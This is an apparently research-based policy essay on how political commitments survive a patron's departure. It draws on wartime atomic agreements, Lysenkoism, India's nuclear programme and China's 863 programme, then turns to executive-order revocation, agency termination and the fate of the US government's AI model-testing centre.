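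By February 1943 the US War Department was asking about British experiments while refusing to describe its own. Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, reminded Harry Hopkins of his assurance that this would be put right. In May Roosevelt again promised to share information, but his officials still withheld it. Bush wanted to give the British only what they could use during the war. Hopkins said that some officials who expected to return to big business wanted to control the commercial uses of atomic energy.

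The leaders finally signed a written agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives the text, which had these main terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent.
- The president would decide what share Britain got of any commercial benefits after the war.
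- Scientists working on the same subjects would exchange information fully, but exchanges about large plants would need separate arrangements.
- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

This settled most of the quarrel for the rest of the war. The agreement did not clearly cover what would happen afterwards, so Churchill raised the subject when he visited Hyde Park in September 1944. He and Roosevelt initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation. In it they promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither country could end the arrangement alone.

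Roosevelt did not show the document to any of his advisers, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Bush first learned of it when he briefed the president some days later, as Atomic Archive recounts. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, did receive a copy, but only to pass on to Lindemann.

When Roosevelt died, Harry Truman knew nothing about the aide-mémoire, and the officials responsible for atomic policy had no authenticated text. *The perils of codewords* (Sweeney, 2018) quotes a book that says clerks filed the American copy with papers on torpedo tubes because of the project's British code name, "Tube Alloys". Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask Britain for a photocopy. Churchill replied, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, that an Air Ministry unit had photographed the document and that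 a trusted officer had flown it out.

### The break after the war

The missing paper does not explain why cooperation ended. Stimson asked for his copy before the Potsdam conference of July 1945, a year before Congress acted. By the end of that month Churchill had lost a general election, so neither of the men who made the promise was still in office.

Truman then made his own promise in November 1945, when he signed a memorandum with Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The three governments soon disagreed about what this meant. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department review, Attlee thought Britain should get help with its new reactors because it had given up its own atomic work during the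 war. Truman replied that he had agreed to share only basic science and that nobody had told him the words meant anything more. American officials also worried about sending plutonium technology to a country so exposed to attack.

Congress settled the matter in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. Andrew Brown notes that the bill originally offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries. The final version made it a crime, punishable by death, to pass on "restricted data", which included civilian information. The Americans considered that the law replaced the wartime agreements, including the aide-mémoire, which was less than two years old.

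McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no Atomic Energy Act if senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. The remark appears in *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and even if McMahon said it, he was talking to a prime minister with a grievance. But when Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper found out about the agreement, they were "very disturbed" that the United States needed British consent to use its own bomb, according to a U.S. State Department record. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* reports that Vandenberg warned in November 1947 that he would seek conditions on aid to Britain unless the government removed the consent clause and got more uranium. Secrecy had prevented Congress from attacking the agreement as well as from defending it.

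Some of the Quebec terms outlasted Roosevelt. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) stresses that Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan in 1945. This was an easy test of the terms, because Churchill had told his officials to go along with whatever the Americans decided. The Combined Policy Committee lasted longer. In 1950, a minister told Parliament that the committee, not any formal agreement, still governed atomic cooperation (Hansard, 1950).

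Britain's share of uranium ore probably helped it more than either signed promise. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, which left Britain with more than it needed and the United States with too little, so Washington reopened talks. A January 1948 deal gave the Americans most of the ore, and Britain gave up its say over the use of the bomb. The committee continued, and the two countries exchanged information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed.

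Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. Congress changed the McMahon Act that year, as a peer recalled in Parallel Parliament's *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence* (2024), and the two countries made a formal defence agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) records ten amendments since then, the latest of which removed the remaining expiry date. The agreement has lasted through 13 changes of president. Unlike the aide-mémoire, it was known to Congress and allowed by law, and Britain had something to offer in return.

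### Niels Bohr's appeals

The aide-mémoire also ended the hopes of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had tried to persuade both leaders to prevent a nuclear arms race. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, described Bohr's efforts in lectures that The New York Review of Books published.

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned how far the bomb project had got. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war, and he thought other countries would soon be able to build such weapons. He therefore wanted the United States and Britain to approach Stalin early about international control. He later argued that if they waited until they had a stock of bombs, the offer might look like an attempt at coercion.

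Bohr had good contacts. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's atomic work, supported him in London, and the Supreme Court judge Felix Frankfurter spoke to Roosevelt on his behalf. But Bohr's meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 went badly. Churchill and Lindemann bickered, and Bohr hardly got a chance to speak. johnw's *The thinkability of nuclear weapons* quotes Bohr's son Aage as saying that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys". Bohr wrote to Churchill six days later, and Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

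Roosevelt gave Bohr an hour and a half on 26 August and left him greatly encouraged. Less than four weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) shows that they also ordered enquiries into his activities to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr. They turned down a proposal to tell the world about the bomb, but Bohr had wanted a private approach to Stalin first.

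Bohr never reached the president again. He had lost Roosevelt's trust seven months before Roosevelt died, if he ever had it. Eleanor Roosevelt used to warn that her husband let visitors believe he agreed with them, often when he didn't.

Bohr's memoranda did somewhat better after Roosevelt's death, when Bush gave them to Stimson. Bush and his colleague James Conant had already reached similar conclusions, and in June 1945 Stimson's advisory committee recommended telling the Soviet government about the bomb before using it. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin only that he had a powerful new weapon, which Stalin already knew from his spies. The 1946 American plan for international control failed when the Soviet Union rejected its inspections. An earlier approach might have failed too. Still, Bohr's idea reached Truman's advisers because several officials shared it, whereas almost nobody in Washington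 could speak up for the promise to Churchill.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, denied that genes existed. He believed that plants could inherit changes their parents had acquired during life, so breeders could "retrain" a crop by treating its seeds. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) explains why he appealed to Soviet leaders. Stalin's seizure of farms had helped cause a famine that killed about 6 million people in 1932 and 1933. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce new crop varieties, but Lysenko promised them in two or three.

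Lysenko's methods did not raise yields, and by 1935 his best-known treatment was damaging seeds. He blamed enemies, an explanation that suited Stalin. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the Soviet Union's leading plant geneticist, in 1940 after Lysenko and an ally complained about him. Vavilov starved to death in prison in 1943.

Biologists kept criticising Lysenko after the war, and on 27 October 1947 he wrote to Stalin for help. Stalin replied four days later that the future belonged to Lysenko's school. The following April Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Communist Party's science section, attacked Lysenko in a speech to officials. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lysenkoism in Biology* recounts that Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign as head of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and that Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance. Lysenko's letters to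 Stalin prevailed even though Zhdanov's office was supposed to oversee science and his father was one of the most powerful men in the party.

In August 1948 the academy met for a week in front of about 700 people. Stalin had personally reviewed Lysenko's speech. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and on the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Ministries then closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks. That autumn alone they dismissed 127 university teachers, 66 of them professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or rank.

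Stalin already believed that acquired traits could be inherited. Lysenko gave him a scientific reason to act on that belief and people to blame for bad harvests. Lysenko could have lost his position even while Stalin was alive. In 1952, with Stalin's permission, a botanical journal published an attack on Lysenko's theory of species.

After Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko kept his influence by promising Nikita Khrushchev bigger harvests. More than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, wrote to the party in 1955 to demand an end to Lysenko's control of biology. The letter led to Lysenko losing the presidency of the agricultural academy, but he stayed on as Khrushchev's personal adviser. Physicists, whose bombs the state needed, set up genetics laboratories inside their own institutes in 1956 and 1957. Time's *Genetics* reports that Khrushchev gradually brought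 Lysenko back as his own power grew, even though Khrushchev admired hybrid corn, a success of the genetics that Lysenko rejected.

The party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Newspapers soon turned on Lysenko, and he lost his institute early in 1965. *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony* gives much of the credit to scientists, who had begun to work against him soon after Stalin's death. Lysenko's fall seems to have required both their campaign and Khrushchev's removal. Through the campaign, the scientists had laboratories, people and a new textbook ready in 1964, but 11 years of work had not removed Lysenko while Khrushchev protected him.

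His fall was a gain for Soviet science, and a reminder that durable policy is not good in itself, since a disastrous policy is easier to get rid of when it depends on one man's favour. Even so, much of Lysenko's system outlasted his patrons. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and Lysenko's followers went on training students. *Lysenkoites raise their heads, February 1969* (1969), an item in the underground bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, reports that a publisher destroyed an entire edition of a Vavilov biography after "a phone call from above". An unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

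### Bhabha, Sarabhai and India's nuclear explosive

The physicist Homi Bhabha ran India's atomic programme from the start and was close to Jawaharlal Nehru, the country's first prime minister. Unlike Churchill with his aide-mémoire, Bhabha had a large organisation behind him. A 1958 government resolution gave the Atomic Energy Commission, which he chaired, full executive and financial powers. The commission's main laboratory was at Trombay, near Bombay.

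Nehru publicly opposed nuclear weapons, but he let Bhabha acquire the means to make them. According to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, in 1958 Nehru approved a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel of a reactor that Canada had helped to build. Bhabha had persuaded the Canadians to accept an assurance of peaceful use instead of formal safeguards. The plant kept a weapon possible, but Bhabha also planned to use plutonium in future power reactors, so The Wire's claim that only a bomb explains the hurry to build it goes a little too far.

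Nehru died in May 1964, and China tested its first atomic bomb that October. Eight days after the test, Bhabha argued for nuclear explosives on Indian radio and gave a very low estimate of their cost. The new prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, was reluctant. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Bhabha persuaded him to support a "peaceful" explosive, which engineers might use to dig a canal. This also helped Shastri, because the people demanding an open weapons programme lost Bhabha, their best advocate. In 1965 Shastri authorised a project to design an underground explosion. In February of that year, Bhabha told an American official that India could produce a device in 18 months, or in six with an American blueprint, according to the Nuclear Museum.

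Shastri died of a heart attack on 11 January 1966, and Bhabha died in an air crash 13 days later. Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, became prime minister on the day of the crash. Her government took four months to appoint Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, a physicist who had founded India's space programme. *Unfriendly guardians* (Ji, 2021) uses records from the prime minister's office to show that Sarabhai had been the favourite from the start.

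Sarabhai disagreed sharply with Bhabha about explosives and stopped the explosion project. At a press conference on 1 June 1966, he called a bomb without a wider defence system a "paper tiger". He also mocked Bhabha's cost estimate, reportedly comparing it to quoting a price for two yards of cloth without counting the loom.

The government had chosen a chairman whose views differed from Bhabha's, so his death alone does not explain this change. India was short of food after two bad harvests and depended on American aid, which some in Washington wanted to use as leverage against an Indian bomb. If Bhabha had lived, he might have met more resistance from Gandhi's office than he had from Nehru. Ji argues that tensions inside India's institutions mattered more than any outside threat.

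The new policy did not last either. By the end of 1968, while Sarabhai was still chairman, scientists at Trombay were quietly working on an explosive again. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Long Pause* (2001) argues that the scientists, not the army or any prime minister, had always been the driving force, and that they kept going whenever nobody stopped them. It is hard to tell how much Sarabhai approved. Rediff, drawing on a biography, describes pressure on him from politicians, officials and his own senior scientists. A study he had commissioned in 1970 concluded that peaceful explosions could pay for themselves, and an extract in ThePrint remarks that he could not have liked this finding.

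Sarabhai died in December 1971, and on 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. For anyone who feared the spread of nuclear weapons, Sarabhai's policy was a good one that did not last. He had changed the commission's position, but the people Bhabha had hired at the laboratory still wanted Bhabha's project and still had the plutonium, so it returned eight years after Bhabha's death.

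### China's 863 Program

In March 1986 four Chinese scientists, who had worked on optics, nuclear weapons and satellites, wrote to Deng Xiaoping to ask for investment in advanced technology. Deng, who had the final word in Chinese politics at the time, endorsed the proposal within days. The resulting programme was named 863, after the year and month of the letter.

Until then the story resembles Bush's ten minutes with Roosevelt. But China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* reports that Deng told the relevant departments to seek advice and begin planning. The government launched the programme in November, eight months after the letter. It covered seven fields, including biology and energy. By the launch, the ministries that would have to work with the programme had helped design it.

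The leadership set aside about 10 billion yuan for the first 15 years. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* describes how the programme worked by the early 2000s:

1. The State Council, China's cabinet, decided whether the programme would continue into the next five-year plan.
2. The programme divided its civilian work into six fields and 19 subjects.
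3. A committee of experts in each field supervised projects, assessed them and gave advice.
4. Panels of experts made the technical decisions within each subject and managed its projects.
5. Each project had a full budget and a leader who answered for the results.

None of these steps depended on Deng. He died in February 1997, and in April 2001 the State Council renewed the programme for another five years. Regular renewal gave officials a known date to change or end the programme, and a reason to prepare a case for keeping it.

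The four scientists' letter produced a lasting budget for the 863 programme, but it did not secure lasting power for scientists. Zhi, Su and colleagues interviewed officials and scientists about China's national research programmes and found that scientists had lost influence over decisions. They attributed this to political leaders' growing interest in commercial products and to managers' dislike of risk. *China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy* (2016), a study of 863's first 30 years, finds that leaders controlled the programme partly through signals that left officials unsure what the leaders wanted.

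In February 2016 the government launched the National Key R&D Program, which absorbed 863 and several other programs. An official statement, translated by CSET (2016), describes this as part of a research funding reform that began in 2014. The work continued under new management, so the change was closer to a merger than to a loss of political support.

The programme's survival does not prove that it was worth the money, and the ministry that reported its benefits also ran it. 863 also never had to survive a leader who wanted to close it, since all of Deng's successors wanted China to catch up in advanced technology. Chinese science agencies can lose power quickly when the leadership wants a change. In March 2023, for example, a reorganisation put a new Communist Party commission above the science ministry and moved some of the ministry's functions elsewhere (Naughton et al., 2023).

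### Comparing the four cases

| Policy | Whose trust it needed | What else supported it | What ended the trust | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American atomic sharing | Roosevelt's, in Churchill | A joint committee; wartime need; uranium | Roosevelt's death in 1945 | Congress stopped most sharing in 1946; a formal agreement came in 1958 |
| Lysenko's control of Soviet biology | Stalin's, then Khrushchev's | Academy posts; censorship; hopes of quick harvests | Khrushchev's removal in 1964 | Genetics returned, but Lysenko's followers kept many posts |
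| India's nuclear explosive | Nehru's, then Shastri's, in Bhabha | A powerful commission; the Trombay laboratory | The deaths of Shastri and Bhabha in 1966 | Sarabhai stopped the project; a test followed in 1974 |
| China's 863 Program | Deng's | A multi-year budget; expert committees; regular renewal | Deng's death in 1997 | Renewal in 2001; merger in 2016 |

A leader's death did not always end the policy. Lysenko kept his influence after Stalin died by promising Khrushchev good harvests, and Bhabha kept his after Nehru died by offering Shastri a way to answer China's bomb without openly building one. Both still ran large organisations when the new leader took office. Churchill had Roosevelt's signed promise, but he lost office within four months of Roosevelt's death and had no ally in Washington whose job was to keep the agreement.

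Organisations outlasted personal trust in all four cases, whether or not that was a good thing. But they did not always keep the policy going. The Combined Policy Committee, for example, kept meeting for years while Britain received little of the information it wanted.

It also mattered how many officials knew about the policy. Several Chinese ministries had helped plan 863, while hardly anyone in Washington had read the aide-mémoire. Trump's AI testing order is better placed than the aide-mémoire was, because he published it and several agencies have worked on the classified framework behind it. A new president would at least find officials who knew what the government had agreed to do. Shared written records are an easy way to protect against losing that knowledge, though two governments can read the same sentence differently, as Truman's and Attlee's did.

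Comparing these four well-known cases cannot show how often policies fail when a patron goes, because historians write about dramatic collapses more than about programmes that quietly carry on. Suppose 100 policies lose their patrons and 30 collapse. If historians write about 15 of the collapses and five of the 70 survivors, three-quarters of the known cases will be collapses, although the true rate is 30%. A single survivor such as 863 can still disprove the claim that such policies always end when their patrons go.

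These cases also don't isolate the effect of losing a patron, because other things changed at the same time. Roosevelt died just before the war ended, and the war had been the main reason for sharing. India lost Shastri and Bhabha during a food crisis. The most encouraging case, 863, has the same weakness. It may have survived because of its budget and committees, or because every later leader wanted what it produced, and both explanations fit equally well. Telling them apart would require a programme with the same protections and a new leader who wanted to close it.

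## Whether laws and public bodies survive a hostile leader

American presidents regularly inherit policies that they dislike, and political scientists have counted how many of these they revoke.

### How often presidents revoke executive orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which compares the orders revoked each year with those still active. This accounts for presidents having had less time to revoke recent orders. Thrower argued that how long an order lasts depends partly on features fixed when the president signs it and partly on the political climate later.

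Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected her data and extended it to January 2021. About three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 orders had never been revoked. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when the order was signed, perhaps because the president had not needed to compromise.

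Presidents of the same party as the original signer made most of the revocations. In 29% of cases the signer revoked his own order, presumably often to replace it with a newer version.

Joe Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, which is unusually short by these figures. But the average order is a poor guide to how long a disputed one will last, because many orders set aside public land or pass routine duties to a cabinet secretary. No party would promise in its platform to repeal those, as the Republicans did with Biden's.

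An order that no president has revoked may also have stopped mattering long ago. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, which accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Lowande and Poznansky explain in their supplement that the vast majority of those orders had already served their purpose, and that the White House called them "obsolete or inactive". They would still have counted as surviving until Reagan revoked them. Excluding Reagan's order lowers the share of orders revoked from about 25% to 19%, although it changed hardly any real policy.

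The political findings are also less solid than they look. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's models, they could make most of the political effects positive, negative or inconclusive by changing the control variables. The most robust result was that presidents revoke more orders when they disagree with the president who signed them. This supports the main worry of people who want AI commitments in law, though the effect is smaller than what happened to Biden's order suggests.

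### Results that outlast the order

Revoking an order does not always undo what it did. Donald Trump built miles of barrier on the Mexican border in his first term, and most of it stayed up after Biden paused construction in 2021. Lowande and Poznansky call this property outcome immutability, the degree to which a policy's results stay in place even if a later president revokes the policy. They counted an order as having hard-to-reverse results if it did at least one of these things:

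- It gave up something the government could not easily recover, for example by selling land or declassifying documents.
- It moved or physically altered property.
- It assigned property or people to a specific purpose, such as a wildlife refuge or a military deployment.

About 41% of the orders qualified. Presidents revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. When Lowande and Poznansky estimated the chance of revocation in the next term, allowing for political conditions, the gap was about 6.6 points. Their explanation is that a president gains less from revoking an order if its results will stay anyway.

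Lowande and Poznansky use oil drilling to show how outcome immutability differs from policy feedback. If a president opens an area of sea to drilling, the companies that invest there will lobby to keep their leases, which is policy feedback. The oil they have already extracted is an immutable outcome, because it will not return to the seabed even if every company goes bankrupt.

Orders with hard-to-reverse results were the majority until the early 1950s but have made up only about a fifth of orders since Reagan. Modern orders more often start a policy process or change how agencies work, and a successor can easily reverse both.

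Trump's AI testing order of June 2026 is mostly of this modern kind. If a later president revoked it, reviews of future models would end. But if a bank had used its early access to a model to repair a flaw in its software, the flaw would stay repaired. Test results that the government had published would stay public. The effects of a harmful decision can also be permanent; for example, no later order could recall a dangerous model once people had downloaded it.

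This finding helps people who work through the leader's confidants. Their access may be brief, but they can use it to ask for things that a later quarrel cannot undo, such as repairs to power grids and banks. A review process is a poor choice because a quarrel could end it.

### How long statutes and agencies last

Congress changes statutes too. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how long major federal laws last before Congress amends them. In Lowande and Poznansky's summary, complex laws are more likely to change because legislators are unsure of their effects when they pass them. Laws that initially divided Congress are also easier for later majorities to amend. An AI safety statute would almost certainly be complex, so its sponsors have reason to seek votes from both parties.

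However, an amendment can improve a policy, and measuring the time until the first change does not distinguish useful updates from attacks. Foster's selection effect also makes it risky to compare statutes with executive orders, since the policies that become statutes usually had stronger supporters to begin with.

Public bodies end more often than the figures on orders might suggest. The political scientist David Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 62% of the American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997. Agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents gained power. An old order can remain on file for decades at no cost, but an agency needs money every year, which gives its opponents a regular chance to close it.

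Lewis later found that agencies lasted longer if they were insulated, meaning that legal features such as fixed terms or separate funding limited a leader's control over them. This is the best statistical evidence in favor of standing bodies. But Congress tends to insulate the agencies it most wants to keep, so some of them would probably have lasted longer anyway.

### Nixon's science advisers

The President's Science Advisory Committee, which had helped Eisenhower hear both sides on nuclear testing, existed because presidents wanted it. By the late 1960s some of its members openly opposed White House policy on missile defence and on an American supersonic airliner. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a government review critical of the airliner, testified against it in Congress in 1970 while Richard Nixon was trying to save it. Congress cut off the airliner's funding the next year.

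After his re-election in 1972, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he sent Congress a plan to abolish the Office of Science and Technology, which supported his science adviser. Congress could have blocked the plan but let it take effect. Nixon's anger at the scientists made them easy to cut, but it is only part of the explanation, because he was also reducing the White House staff at the time.

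The committee ended when one president lost patience with it. Three years later Congress passed a law creating its successor, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has lasted through nine changes of president. This supports the case for establishing standing bodies in law. The office's director is now Michael Kratsios, one of the officials involved in overseeing the government's AI testing.

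But the law could not make presidents listen. Trump left the office without a confirmed director for nearly two years of his first term. The office remained, but it largely stopped serving its main purpose, which was to give the president scientific advice from someone he had chosen.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 as its own source of technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office, and the president had no control over it. Over 23 years it published about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to genetic engineering.

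Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut their own spending first. The Office of Technology Assessment cost only about $22 million a year, but it was a convenient target. Some Republicans also thought its reports favoured Democratic positions, especially the reports that doubted Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, thought members could consult scientists themselves. The House voted at one point to rescue the office with money from the Library of Congress, but the final spending bill left the office out, and it closed in September 1995.

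Congress never repealed the 1972 statute, which is still in force but has no office to carry it out. Formal repeal would have needed its own vote and the president's signature, so opponents instead kept the office's money out of a yearly spending bill that had to pass anyway. Even if a law gave CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a permanent legal basis, Congress could still defund it in the same way.

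The loss of the office is some evidence that organised support helps a public body survive. Its main users were congressional committees, whose leaders changed with the election, and few people outside Washington had any stake in it. It had tried hard to be neutral, so neither party saw it as its own. Its reports are still available, which is a small example of outcome immutability.

### The TikTok law

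The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding, but a president can also decline to enforce a law while the agencies responsible for it stay fully funded. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app. After that date, companies such as Apple and Google could owe penalties of up to $5,000 per user if they kept distributing it. Large majorities of both parties supported the law, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline.

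Trump could not repeal the TikTok law alone, but he could suspend it. Rozenshtein's *Trump Orders 75-Day Pause on TikTok Law Enforcement* (2025) reports that Trump told the Justice Department on his first day back in office not to enforce the law for 75 days. He later extended the pause several times. The law allowed one 90-day extension, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* argues that such a certification would have been false, so Trump gave the companies promises instead.

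Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but came out against a ban in March 2024, soon after meeting Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose firm held a large stake in ByteDance. Trump said they had not discussed the app. He had another reason to change his mind, since he believed TikTok helped him with young voters.

Attorney General Pam Bondi told the technology companies in letters that they had broken no law and owed nothing. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the letters relied on Trump's view that a sudden shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs. If courts accepted that argument, a president could probably use it against an AI law too, because nearly every dispute about advanced AI involves competition with China.

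The companies were still taking a risk. Lawfare warned that Trump's promises might not bind a later administration and put the potential liability at nearly a trillion dollars. A penalty of $5,000 for each of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users comes to $850 billion. Apple and Google took the risk seriously enough to keep TikTok out of their app stores for almost four weeks, until they received Bondi's letters.

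Nobody forced Trump to enforce the law. An academic quoted in an Associated Press story in the Star Herald asked "Who's the constituency?", since the app's users were happy to keep it. According to the story, anyone who sued would have had to show that the delay had harmed them. The law also left enforcement to the attorney general, who works for the president.

The TikTok ban formally applied for a year, until 22 January 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Efforts to ban TikTok in the United States*. It ended when a joint venture took over the American business. ByteDance kept a stake just under the law's 20% limit on foreign ownership, so the law seems to have shaped the deal even though nobody was enforcing it. But the Center for American Progress objects in *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* that the terms may never become public, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge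 whether the deal solved the problem that worried Congress.

Of these cases, the affair is the strongest evidence against relying on a statute alone. An AI testing law would have one advantage over the law in that case, because few voters would miss a model whose release the government had delayed. The testing law would be much safer if someone outside the federal government could enforce it, as state attorneys general could under the FRONTIER Act.

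### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress also used to protect laws from the president by protecting the people who enforced them. Many statutes let the president dismiss members of a commission only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in 1935 in Humphrey's Executor, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

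In his second term Trump dismissed dozens of officials who had such protection, including Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled in his favour by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to one person, the president.
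2. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will.
3. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which are uses of executive power.
4. Congress therefore cannot protect its commissioners, and the 1935 decision was wrong.

The three dissenting justices thought the history was much less clear and predicted "chaos" for agencies and lower courts. They also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be an exception. In a separate case the same day, the Court had kept the protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

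The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections that are now doubtful. A new AI regulator would have no historical tradition to support such protection. If it wrote binding safety rules or fined developers, a hostile president could very probably dismiss its leaders on his first day. Congress might be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tested models by agreement with their developers, because the Court linked executive power to carrying out a law "against private parties" and did not define the outer limits of that power. Such a body would have little power over companies. The Court also left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials below the heads of agencies.

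The decision also weakens the statistical case for insulating agencies, because the agencies Lewis studied had legal protections that Congress can no longer rely on. His results may still apply to other features, such as a separate budget or a position outside any cabinet department.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate confirmation for more officials, require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority for a decision, and make an agency follow set procedures before it acts. The Court has never questioned general procedural rules of that kind.

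Requirements for a quorum or a large majority make it harder for a president to use an agency for his own ends. But a president hostile to AI safety rules would usually want the agency to do nothing, and these requirements could help him. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost the quorum it needs to decide cases, and it lacked one for most of that year.

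The ruling gives people who want policy to stay easy to change a stronger case for narrow laws. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that presidents will want to keep their power over these agencies, so Congress may need enough votes to override a veto if it wants to take that power back. If Congress gives an AI regulator broad power now, every later president could therefore use it, including one who wanted to punish a particular company.

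### The American testing centre under Trump

Biden's Commerce Department created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The next president was hostile to Biden's AI policy, but his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025 rather than closing it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained of past censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but kept the centre's main work. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and examine foreign models for hidden flaws. It also gained the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

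MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission survived because of support from both parties, industry and the public. He had an interest in saying this, because he works for ARI, which campaigns for such testing. But there is other evidence of industry support. CIO Dive, a trade publication, quotes the Information Technology Industry Council as welcoming voluntary testing and asking Congress and the administration to give the centre enough resources. No statute protected the centre in 2025, so its survival is fairly good evidence that organised support can provide some of the protection a statute would.

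By May 2026 the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and explained that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that the tests would reveal more.

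The centre's position worsened during the same year:

- **April:** The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer.
- **May:** The Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, without explanation.
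- **June:** The administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.
- **July:** Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, the head of NIST took over as acting director.
- **October:** The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

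The stop on publishing was not complete. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the press reported the stop. In a letter that month, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked the White House to let it publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Politicians in both parties support reports that embarrass a Chinese competitor, but a report on an American model may annoy a company whose head can call the president.

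The centre has since changed its name again to match Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current mandate, which repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's written duties barely changed while it lost two directors and much of its public voice.

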